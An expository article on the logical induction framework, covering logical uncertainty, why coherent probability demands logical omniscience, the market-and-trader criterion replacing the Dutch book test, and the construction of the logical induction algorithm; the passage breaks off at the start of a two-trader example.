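# Logical induction as a model of a reasoner that corrects its own early errors

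## Why a reasoner can be wrong about what already follows from its beliefs

A reasoner can accept all the right axioms and still be unsure, or wrong, about what follows from them. This is an old problem, and standard probability theory does not allow for it. Logical induction, a mathematical framework from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, addresses it by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as more theorems are proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer program that can start with poor probability estimates for statements of arithmetic, and proves that these estimates become good, in several exact senses, if the program runs for long enough.

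### Two ways of not knowing

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An observer can know exactly which program the computer runs and still not know what it will output. The output may depend on the input, and the input on a coin toss that the observer did not see. Someone has to look at the coin to resolve that uncertainty, because thinking will not help. Or the program may print whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. In that case, the observer has had all the information from the start but has not done the computation.

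Doubt about the coin is empirical uncertainty, and doubt about the digit is logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. Thinking alone could remove it, given enough time.

People constantly face this sort of doubt and mostly cope with it. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that if nobody has checked a very large number N for divisors, a reasonable guess at the chance that it is prime is about 1 in ln N, even though nothing about N is random. For a number near 10¹⁰⁰, that is about 1 in 230.

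People can also be wrong about what follows from their beliefs. In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski borrows an example from the logician Haim Gaifman. The 17th-century scholar Marin Mersenne believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, but a 1903 proof showed that it is not. His belief, combined with his other beliefs about multiplication and primes, implies that 0 = 1, yet it would be harsh to call him irrational for it.

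Software can face this problem too. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers programs that can read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program can read all of an unfamiliar opponent's code, but it may need to judge how likely the opponent is to act in a given way before any proof is available.

### The vocabulary of proof and belief

In logic, a *theory* is a set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. The last sentence in the list is a *theorem*. To refute a sentence is to prove its negation. A sentence is *decidable* if the theory proves or refutes it, and *independent* of the theory otherwise. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if its axioms are true, leaves some sentences independent, including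 one that expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Claims about particular digits of π are always decidable, because a program can compute any digit and the record of the computation can serve as a proof.

A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. *Calibration* is agreement between credences and how often claims turn out to be true. If a reasoner is well calibrated, about 30 percent of the claims it believes to degree 0.3 are true. Calibration is a property of groups of claims. A reasoner that gives credence 0.1 to each of a thousand claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" is well calibrated if about a hundred of them are true, even though each claim was already either true or false.

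### Why a coherent reasoner cannot doubt a digit

Those credences of 0.1 violate the laws of probability, even though they seem like the obvious ones to hold.

Yuan calls an assignment of probabilities to sentences *coherent* if it meets three conditions. A trivially true sentence gets probability 1. Equivalent sentences get the same probability. And for any sentences A and B,

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

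If A implies B, then "A and B" is equivalent to A, so P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A) = P(A) + P(B and not A). The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). A coherent reasoner is therefore at least as sure of a consequence as of the claim that implies it.

Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose B is true. An implication with a true conclusion holds whatever its premise, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies B. So, as Garrabrant and colleagues put it, a perfect Bayesian (a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability exactly) must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and the reasoner's credence in B must be 0. The reasoner therefore cannot hold a credence between 0 and 1 in B, and for the same reason cannot assign a half to the parity question.

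Philosophers call a reasoner *logically omniscient* if it already believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Coherence requires logical omniscience. Yuan states a theorem, which he believes is due to Gaifman, about the coherent assignments that give every axiom of a theory probability 1. They are exactly the ones that come from a probability distribution over the theory's *models*, the mathematical structures in which all its axioms hold. A theorem of the theory is true in every model, so it gets probability 1. An independent sentence, which the axioms neither prove nor disprove, is true in some models and false in others, so it may get a probability in between. A coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure only about independent sentences, but a reasoner that has to work out proofs also needs to be unsure about sentences that the axioms settle and it has not yet proved or disproved.

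In *Logical Induction*, the abstract of a Cambridge talk, Garriga Alonso (2018) notes that probability theory requires a probability of 1 or 0 even for unsettled conjectures, such as the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, and that no computable agent can supply those values in general. *Embedded Agency* gives the stronger result that no computable distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory.

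No program can compute coherent probabilities that give the axioms of arithmetic probability 1. To sketch the proof, suppose one could. A second program could then go through all sentences in order, keeping each sentence or its negation, whichever still has positive probability together with everything kept so far. Coherence guarantees that at least one does. The second program would therefore write out a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, which the incompleteness theorems of Gödel and his successors rule out.

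The usual defence of coherence is an argument about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a reasoner with incoherent credences is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that the reasoner would accept and that is certain to lose money. The argument carries less weight when the bets are about logical facts, such as the digits of π. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. A bookmaker with a faster computer could, for example, know a digit of π that the reasoner has not yet computed. The argument therefore shows that ignorance of logical facts can lose a reasoner money, but not that such ignorance is irrational.

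### What earlier work left open

One line of work tried to weaken the requirements for reasonable beliefs. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) called a body of beliefs reasonable if reasoning from it reveals no contradiction, and he proposed to assume that a body of beliefs is reasonable until a contradiction appears. A contradiction may then indicate that some judgment should be dropped. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to Good and credit him with a weakened form of coherence for limited reasoners. His book's section on beliefs about mathematical theorems is less than a page long. A reasoner can use a test for contradictions to reject sets of beliefs, but the test does not explain how to arrive at a credence of 0.1 in a digit.

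*Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a 1967 paper by the philosopher Ian Hacking, considers a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed requiring P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. By that standard Mersenne did nothing wrong, since the refutation came centuries after him. But Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the reasoner should believe before it has a proof, when it only suspects a connection. Under Hacking's rule, a reasoner could be nearly sure, for no reason, that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 9 without violating any implication it had proved.

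Other logicians asked what a reasoner with unlimited time would believe about sentences. Rudolf Carnap had defined probabilities over a small fragment of a formal language, without the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, extended the idea to a full first-order language, the kind in which logicians write ordinary mathematics. The 2016 paper uses his notion of coherence, which describes ideal belief. Gaifman and Snir (1982) developed the theory in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, where possible worlds can differ in how coins fall but all share the same arithmetic. Every purely mathematical sentence, including independent ones, therefore gets probability 1 or 0.

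In 2012, Demski defined a set of ideal beliefs that a computer can at least approach. He imagined a simple random process that builds a theory by drawing sentences one after another, with short ones more likely, and discarding any that contradict those already accepted. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears in the resulting infinite list. A provable sentence can never contradict the list, so it is eventually accepted and has probability 1, which means that a reasoner with these ideal beliefs would again be logically omniscient.

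No program can carry out the process as described, because no program can always tell whether a list of sentences is consistent. Demski therefore gives an approximation. In each round, the program draws sentences one at a time. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for a time t and removes the last sentence if it finds one. The round ends when either A or its negation appears, and the program records which one appeared. It then increases t by one and starts again. Undetected contradictions become rarer as t grows, and the share of rounds that end in A approaches the ideal probability.

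Demski's reasoner starts with errors and improves by thinking. At any finite stage, it treats a theorem whose proof is too long to find as it would an unprovable sentence, judging it by how well it fits the evidence. Demski did not offer this as a full solution. He noted, for instance, that the reasoner's belief in a general law does not rise to 1 as confirming instances accumulate.

Another, plainer failure came up in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, where a participant supposed that some property holds for exactly 90 percent of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰. Asked whether one arbitrary number in that range has the property, a sensible reasoner would give a probability of 0.9, but Demski's scheme gives roughly 0.5 because it follows proofs and does not generalise from frequencies. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) proposed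 a test of this ability, using an infinite sequence of sentences about first digits, as a baseline for any method of quickly assigning probabilities.

### Seventeen things to want

By 2016, researchers had proposed partial answers but had not agreed on what a full one would look like. Garrabrant and colleagues responded by collecting the conditions that earlier writers had wanted good reasoning to meet. They list seventeen of these "desiderata" and claim that their algorithm meets the first twelve.

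| | Desideratum | What it asks | Status in the 2016 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can produce and refine the beliefs | Built in |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | The beliefs that the reasoner approaches are coherent | Follows |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Credences respect known relations between claims before anyone can settle the claims | Follows |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Lacking better knowledge, credence matches the rate at which similar claims are true | Follows |
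| 5 | Calibration | Of claims believed to degree p, about a fraction p are true | Follows |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No extreme credence without a proof | Follows |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list gets some credence above 0 | Follows |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | With enough time, predictions match those of an ideal, uncomputable sequence predictor | Follows |
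| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional credences roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Follows |
| 10 | Introspection | The reasoner knows what it knows | Follows |
| 11 | Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Follows |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice | Built in |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Credence in "for every x" nears 1 as the instances seen near all of them | Not met |
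| 14 | Efficiency | The algorithm is fast enough to use | Not met |
| 15 | Decision rationality | Effort goes to the claims that matter for a decision | Not met |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow from an impossibility | Unclear |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | A new theory earns credit for explaining facts already known | Unclear |

The paper's main argument is in the last column. The algorithm is designed to meet only two of the conditions: a computer can run it, and no fast betting strategy can make unlimited money from it at limited risk. Ten others follow as theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues take this as evidence that the betting condition captures part of what good reasoning about logic is, much as the many good properties that follow from the Dutch book condition support ordinary probability theory. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical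 Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the shorter version, leaves out the proofs and lists only the twelve conditions that the algorithm meets, not the ones it fails.

One of the failures is unavoidable, because no reasoner can satisfy conditions 1, 2 and 13 together. Even where the algorithm succeeds, a property that holds only in the limit may guarantee very little on any given day. For example, a program that outputs a single number cannot output both 0 and 1 on input 7. A reasoner could be certain of both claims until it can run the program, then correct itself, and still count as coherent in the limit. Condition 3 is meant to exclude this, but Garrabrant and colleagues grant that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm does where it meets a condition only asymptotically, or with errors that shrink slowly.

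According to "Logical Induction", the algorithm uses its resources badly, has no way of choosing what to think about, and has poor known bounds on how fast it improves. The paper calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Logical induction is interesting because its theorems apply to a reasoner that nobody had to set up correctly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has claimed that roughly right components are enough to start from, and logical induction is a case precise enough to check. The question is which errors a reasoner is guaranteed to correct if it starts with bad beliefs and a sound way of revising them.

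## Beliefs as market prices and the test they must pass

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices at which it must buy and sell bets. Instead of coherence, they require that no fast betting strategy can make unlimited money from the reasoner at limited risk. A reasoner can pass this test while still ignorant of most theorems.

### Prices and proofs

A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose on some day the reasoner gives probability 0.98 to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone may then buy shares in the conjecture from the reasoner, or sell shares to it, at 98 cents each. A *market* is a computable sequence of daily price lists, each giving every sentence a rational price between 0 and 1. Pₙ(A) is the price of sentence A on day n.

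Garrabrant and colleagues picture a large spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The reasoner fills in one column of prices a day. Writing the prices down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more effort. Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but with a few dozen ones they have to stop and count. Someone who notices that only the number of ones matters can program a computer to fill in many of the cells for such sentences each day. The definition of a market doesn't require the prices to be good, so a spreadsheet with 0.5 in every cell is also a market.

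A *deductive process* supplies the facts that show which prices were wrong. It is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. It could be a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In the 2016 paper's standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem appears eventually, but one whose shortest proof has a billion characters appears only on day one billion. A good reasoner would price many such theorems near $1 long before then.

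### Plausible worlds

Garrabrant and colleagues use *worlds* to define what a share may be worth before a proof arrives. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and respects the logical connectives. For example, it must make "A and B" true exactly when it makes both A and B true, and "not A" true exactly when it makes A false.

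This standard is deliberately weak. The sentences "the 87,653rd digit of π is even" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is odd" cannot both be true, but the rules for "and", "or" and "not" are not enough to show this. A world that makes both true therefore remains plausible until the deductive process produces theorems that exclude it. Even a world that makes "1 + 1 = 2" false is plausible until the process proves that sentence.

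The weak standard is useful because a reasoner can apply it. For any finite list of sentences, a program can go through the assignments of true and false and discard those that violate the rules of the logical connectives or contradict Dₙ. No program can decide in general whether an assignment is consistent with all of arithmetic. If the deductive process is complete for a theory, the worlds it never excludes are exactly those consistent with the theory.

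### Traders

A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n takes the prices up to and including that day and returns an order to buy or sell shares, including fractions of a share. A trader can also sell shares it does not own, in which case it owes 1 dollar per share if the sentence is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a trader that has a basic grasp of arithmetic and doubts about Goldbach's conjecture.

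| Sentence | Price | Order | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | buy 4 | $3.60 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | sell 3 | −$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 | −$0.98 |

The order costs $2.47. In a world where 1 + 1 = 2 and Goldbach's conjecture is true, the four shares pay $4 and the trader owes $1 on the conjecture, for a gain of $0.53. If the conjecture is false, the gain is $1.53. The reasoner sees every trade as fair, with a net value of exactly zero, because the cash that changes hands equals the value of the shares at its own prices. Any profit appears only when the shares are valued by what they pay in a plausible world.

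A strategy can also depend on the prices. One trader in the 2016 paper compares the prices of A and "not not A", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades of each equals the price gap in dollars. If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 60 cents, it buys 0.2 shares of A and sells 0.2 shares of "not not A". It takes in 4 cents, and its two positions cancel in every plausible world. Its gain on any day is the square of the gap, and it does not have to wait for a proof.

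The test counts only *efficiently computable* traders, which can produce their strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by some polynomial in n. A trader can therefore compute for longer each day. If its bound is n², for instance, it has a million steps on day 1,000.

### When a trader exploits the market

If a trader's trades through day n are T₁, …, Tₙ, including the cash paid and received, then W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is their total value in world W. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days n and all worlds W plausible on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader's losses never exceed some fixed amount in any world plausible at the time, while its possible gains have no limit.

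Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the proof arrives on day 100.

| Day | Shares | Total paid | Worst plausible net worth | Best plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5 | −$5 | +$5 |
| 99 | 99 | $49.50 | −$49.50 | +$49.50 |
| 100 | 100 | $50 | +$50 | +$50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500 | +$500 | +$500 |

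Through day 99, some plausible worlds make the sentence false and the shares worthless. From day 100, every plausible world makes it true, and each new share costs 50 cents and is worth a dollar. In general, if the proof arrives on day t, the trader's lowest net worth in any plausible world is −(t − 1)/2 dollars, on day t − 1. From day t onwards, its net worth on day n is n/2 dollars in every plausible world. The trader exploits the market because its net worth is bounded below and unbounded above.

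If the sentence were independent of the theory, it would never be proved. The worst value would keep falling by 50 cents a day, and this trader would not exploit the market. A reasoner can therefore keep an independent sentence at 50 cents indefinitely without being exploited by a trader who buys it every day.

Traders can still exploit bad prices on independent sentences. Suppose that arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. Both sentences are then independent, since refuting either one would prove the other. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all.

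| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both false | $0 | −$5 |
| Only A true | $10 | +$5 |
| Only B true | $10 | +$5 |
| Both true | $20 | +$15 |

Once the deductive process includes "A or B", the world in the first row is no longer plausible. The shares are then worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world, although no proof will ever show which of them pay. If the market keeps these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase and gain at least another 5 dollars each time. A real bookmaker could never settle the separate bets on A and B, but the definition of exploitation does not require settlement. The test can therefore constrain a reasoner's beliefs about questions that its axioms leave open.

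### The logical induction criterion

A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a *logical inductor*.

The criterion applies to the whole infinite sequence of prices. The trader that compares A with "not not A" is never in debt, and its total gain is the sum of the squared gaps, so in a logical inductor that sum must be finite. The reasoner could leave a gap of 20 cents for a million days, but not forever.

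The same goes for a single digit of π. Suppose the reasoner always prices "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7" at 10 cents. One trader buys a share every day and another sells a share every day. Both strategies are easy to compute, even if nobody can tell in advance which one is right. Until the deductive process settles the digit, each trader is losing money in some plausible worlds. After that, one of them gains on every trade, so the price cannot stay at 10 cents for ever. The test therefore allows the reasoner to be unsure until the digit is settled, but requires it to give up the doubt eventually.

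In their informal argument for the criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues extend this reasoning to patterns. If some polynomial-time method identifies a pattern in logic and the prices never come to reflect it, a trader can use the method to make money. The criterion limits each trader's gains, but it sets no single limit for all traders. A trader that makes a finite profit from an early mistake could have made a thousand times as much by placing orders a thousand times as large.

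### Why traders have to react gradually

Traders' orders must also be continuous functions of the prices, so a small change in price can cause only a small change in the order. Without this rule, no computable market could pass the test, because a sentence can refer to its own price.

Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys one share when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise gains at least 50 cents at any price. If the reasoner sets the price at 49 cents, the sentence is true, and the trader's share pays a dollar. If it sets the price at 50 cents, the sentence is false, and the trader keeps the 50 cents it collected. The trader could make unlimited gains without ever risking more than a dollar if it used a new sentence of this kind for each bet and waited for the deductive process to settle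 one bet before placing the next.

A continuous trader cannot jump from buying to selling in this way. It could, for example, buy a full share at 49 cents or less, sell a full share at 51 cents or more, and adjust its order steadily in between, so that it does nothing at 50 cents. The reasoner can set that price and lose nothing to this trader, even though the sentence is then false. More generally, if a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. The algorithm uses this fact to find its prices, and the same fact keeps the reasoner's beliefs about self-referring sentences from becoming paradoxical.

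Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can see the prices. This limit hinders an ordinary trader only slightly. The rule "buy one share if the price is below 60 cents" can become "buy nothing at 60 cents, one share at 59 cents or less, and a proportionate amount in between". A trader that would profit from a lasting error under the sharp rule can usually profit under a smoothed one.

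### How the test differs from a Dutch book

The classical Dutch book argument tests a single set of credences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent believes a sentence and its negation each to degree 0.51. A bookmaker sells the agent two bets for a total of $1.02, one that pays $1 if the sentence is true and one that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one bet pays, so the agent loses 2 cents either way. The Dutch book theorem shows that a guaranteed loss is possible whenever credences violate the laws of probability. A converse theorem, proved independently by Lehman and Kemeny in 1955, rules out a guaranteed loss when credences obey those laws.

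According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both theorems depend on what counts as a sure loss. If a loss is sure whenever logic guarantees it, a reasoner with any credence below 1 in a logical truth is exposed to one. At a credence of 0.1, for example, it would sell for 10 cents a bet that is certain to pay the buyer a dollar. If a loss is sure only when someone can foresee it, a reasoner can give some credence to a necessary falsehood without facing a sure loss. Logical induction resolves this by counting a loss as sure on day n if it occurs in every world plausible on that day.

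| | Classical Dutch book | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Credences at one time | Prices over an endless run of days |
| Who may bet | Anyone, with any logical knowledge | Continuous, polynomial-time traders |
| Who judges the bets | All logically possible worlds | The worlds plausible on each day |
| What counts as failure | Any sure loss, however small | Unlimited possible gains at limited risk |

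The criterion allows finite losses because any reasoner that has to wait for proofs will suffer some. Whenever it prices a theorem below 1 dollar, a trader that happens to buy the theorem makes money, and only a logically omniscient reasoner could prevent all such gains. The criterion also allows a logical inductor to price a bet on a remote digit of π, an example Hacking took from the statistician Leonard Savage, without the lengthy computation needed to find the digit. If the price turns out to be wrong, the inductor accepts a limited loss.

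The limit on the trader's own losses is needed for a different reason. Without it, good prices could fail the test because of a trader that takes on unlimited debt. Suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is even" at 50 cents for each n, which seems sensible for digits it cannot predict. A trader buys one share, doubles its order after every loss, and returns to one share after every win. Each win leaves it 50 cents ahead of where the run began. If the digits are as irregular as they look, its winnings grow without limit, but so do its debts during the longest losing runs.

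The limit on computing time is also necessary. With unlimited time, a trader could run the reasoner's program to find the price it is about to set on a sentence about that price, then place a fixed order to buy or sell. The continuity rule would allow this order because it does not depend on the prices. No computable market could withstand every trader of this kind, so the reasoner needs more computing time than the traders that test it.

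Finding a Dutch book can take a great deal of computation. A reader's comment on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, describes n claims of the form "p and not q and r". A bet on each claim costs 1 dollar and pays n + 1 dollars if the claim is true. Someone who buys all n bets makes a profit if at least one claim is true and loses n dollars otherwise, so the profit is certain only if at least one claim is true in every possible case. The commenter notes that checking this is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that always finishes in polynomial time. A reasoner that had to avoid every Dutch book would have to solve all such problems before setting its prices.

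The time limit does not, however, let any particular contradiction last forever, because some trader has the right bets against it built in from the start. The limit protects the reasoner only against strategies that have to keep finding new errors faster than a polynomial-time program can. Garrabrant and colleagues chose the polynomial limit for mathematical convenience, and they say in the shorter 2017 version of their paper that the choice is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would yield less capable reasoners that run faster.

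The new test is stricter than the old one in one respect. Coherent credences can give an independent sentence probability 0 without allowing a Dutch book. But if a market prices the sentence at 0, a trader can take a free share every day. The trader never loses anything, and its net worth grows without limit in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true. This counts as exploitation, even though the trader is never guaranteed a profit.

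Philosophers have long disputed whether being open to a loss makes a person irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can refuse to bet, and that a bookmaker could reverse the bets and give an incoherent person a sure gain. A third objection is that someone who knows nothing about the status of a logical truth seems more reasonable giving it a credence of 0.5 than 1, although only a credence of 1 is safe from a sure loss. The relaxed test answers the third objection because it allows a period of ignorance. The first two still apply to anyone who treats the criterion as a definition of rationality, but they do not affect the mathematics, because the results that follow from the absence of an exploiting trader hold whether or not anyone places a bet.

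Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market can pass this test by showing how to construct one for every deductive process. The test is so broad that it might have been impossible for any program to pass.

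## How the algorithm sets its beliefs each day

Garrabrant and colleagues call the program that passes this test LIA, for "logical induction algorithm". LIA has to withstand infinitely many traders, so each day a subroutine called the trading firm combines a growing number of them into a single strategy. It uses another subroutine, the budgeter, to limit what each trader can lose. A third subroutine, the market maker, then sets prices at which the combined strategy gains almost nothing, and these prices are the reasoner's beliefs for the day.

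### The market maker

The market maker takes as input a trader's strategy for day n and the price lists of all earlier days. A strategy gives an order for every possible list of prices, so the market maker can compute how the trader would respond to any prices before setting them. It then outputs prices for day n at which the trader's order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, which on day 10 is less than a tenth of a cent.

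The simplest case is a trader that deals in only one sentence. If the trader would still buy at $1, the market maker sets the price at $1, and the trader cannot profit because a share never pays more than that. If the trader would still sell at $0, the market maker sets the price at $0, and the trader receives nothing for its shares. In all other cases, continuity guarantees a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

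With several sentences, the order for one may depend on the price of another, so the market maker cannot treat them separately. Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule that adjusts all the prices at once. For each sentence A,

new price of A = max(0, min(1, old price of A + shares of A ordered at the old prices)).

The rule raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. A list of k such prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that any continuous function from such a cube to itself maps at least one point to itself. At prices the rule leaves unchanged, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot make a profit in any world.

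There may be many fixed points. For example, if the trader buys whichever of A and "not not A" is cheaper, every pair of equal prices is a fixed point. The market maker has to set the two prices equal, but both could be 10 cents or both could be 90.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not provide a way to find it. Repeating the adjustment may never reach it. Suppose a trader orders 1.1 − 2p shares of a sentence at price p, where a negative number means a sale. The fixed point is 0.55, but if the price starts at 0.40, the adjustment alternates between 0.70 and 0.40 forever.

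The market maker instead tries lists of rational prices one after another and stops at the first that keeps the trader's gain to 2⁻ⁿ dollars or less in every world. Some list must qualify, because the gain is at most zero at the fixed point and changes continuously around it. Each list takes a finite amount of work to check, since the strategy mentions only finitely many sentences, so the search always finishes. It is slow, because a strategy that mentions 20 sentences has about a million assignments of true and false to check for each list.

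The permitted gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1 dollar. If the market maker sets prices against the same trader every day, that trader's total gain never exceeds 1 dollar in any world.

The market maker does not use the deductive process, so it limits the trading strategy's possible gains in every world, including those that the theorems have already excluded. It prices every sentence that the strategy does not mention at 0. LIA therefore starts out pricing nearly all sentences at 0, whether they are true or false, and it may price "1 + 1 = 2" at 0 until some trader bets on it.

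### The budgeter

In the merged firm, one trader's losses can cancel another's gains. If one trader loses a dollar for every dollar that another makes, the firm gains nothing, and the market maker does not need to change the prices that the successful trader is exploiting. The budgeter prevents this by limiting each trader's losses.

Its inputs are a budget of b dollars, a trader's strategies up to day n, the past prices and the theorems proved so far. For each plausible world W, it works out two amounts:

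- M(W), the money the trader has left in W, which is b plus the net worth of its earlier trades
- L(W), the amount the trader would lose in W on today's order

It then multiplies the whole order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, L(W) / M(W)).

If the trader can afford its worst possible loss, the factor is 1 and the order doesn't change. If the trader would lose $2 in some plausible world and has 50 cents left in that world, the factor is at most 1/4. The day's prices are not yet fixed, so L(W) is a function of them. The budgeter's output is therefore another strategy, still continuous in the prices.

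For example, a trader might buy shares at 50 cents each, starting with one and doubling its order after every loss. With a budget of $2, it loses 50 cents on its first bet and $1 on its second. Its third order, for four shares, would risk $2 when it has 50 cents left, so the budgeter cuts the order to one share.

The reduced order is also the last one the trader places with this budget. Each day, the budgeter checks whether the trader's original trades would have used up the budget in at least one world that was plausible on an earlier day. If so, it returns an empty order, even if the trader's reduced bet turns out to win.

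A budgeted trader therefore never loses more than b dollars in any plausible world, and the budgeter does not change the trades of a trader whose losses always stay below b. A trader that exploits the market has, by definition, some limit on its losses, so it still exploits the market if its budget is larger than that limit.

LIA uses the deductive process only for this budgeting. A new theorem rules out some worlds, which changes how much money each trader has left in the worst remaining world. Traders that bet against the theorem lose that bet in every remaining world, and those that bet on it no longer have to allow for losing.

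### The trading firm

The trading firm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. No program can decide in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues list every pair of a program and a polynomial f instead. On day n, the firm runs the program for at most f(n) steps. If the program produces a valid trading strategy within that limit, the firm uses it. Otherwise, that trader does nothing. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list.

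Trader number k joins the firm on day k, so there are n traders on day n. The firm runs each trader with every whole-dollar budget: 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. It needs all these copies because it cannot tell in advance how large a loss a good trader may have to bear before it succeeds. If Bₙ(k, b) is the order of trader k on day n with a budget of b dollars, the firm's order is

Fₙ = Σₖ Σ_b 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ · Bₙ(k, b),

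where k runs from 1 to n and b runs over all positive whole numbers. Trader 1 with a budget of $1 has a weight of 1/4. Trader 10 with a budget of $5 has a weight of 1/32,768.

The sum over budgets has infinitely many terms, but a program can still compute it. On any day, there is a limit to how much the traders could have lost so far. All copies of a trader whose budgets exceed that limit place the same order, so the firm can add up their weights and treat them as one.

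The weights also limit the firm's losses. A copy with budget b loses at most b dollars, so the firm loses at most the sum of b · 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b. Since 2⁻ᵏ sums to 1 over all k and b · 2⁻ᵇ sums to 2 over all b, the firm never loses more than 2 dollars in any plausible world, no matter how many traders join.

This means that if any trader on the list exploits the market, the firm does too. Suppose trader k exploits it. Joining on day k rather than day 1 changes its net worth by a limited amount, so it still exploits the market, and it does so with some budget b. The firm's net worth is then at least

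2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (net worth of that copy) − 2 dollars.

The weight may be tiny, but it is fixed, and the copy's possible gains have no limit, so the firm's have no limit either. The firm's losses stay within 2 dollars.

### The daily loop and the proof

LIA repeats the same steps each day. The trading firm reads the prices of all earlier days and produces its strategy Fₙ. The market maker takes this strategy and the same earlier prices and computes

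Pₙ = MarketMaker(Fₙ, P₁, …, Pₙ₋₁).

The algorithm adds the new list Pₙ to the record. The next day, one more trader joins the firm, the deductive process may have supplied new theorems, and the budgeter updates how much each trader can still lose.

Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploits LIA's prices. Then the trading firm also exploits them, so its possible gains have no limit. But the market maker sets every day's prices against the firm's strategy, which keeps the firm's total gain to at most a dollar in any world. This is a contradiction, so no efficiently computable trader exploits LIA's prices, and LIA is a logical inductor.

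The argument doesn't assume that the first traders on the list are good or that the early prices are close to the truth. It also implies that each copy can gain at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars, though this limit grows quickly with the trader's position on the list.

### A market with two traders

An example with two traders shows how the prices improve. Suppose the reasoner prices a series of sentences, all theorems, and the deductive process proves each one before the market maker prices the next. One trader always buys 0.9 − p shares at price p, as if the fair price were 90 cents. The other always sells p − 0.2 shares, as if the fair price were 20 cents. Each has a budget of 50 cents.

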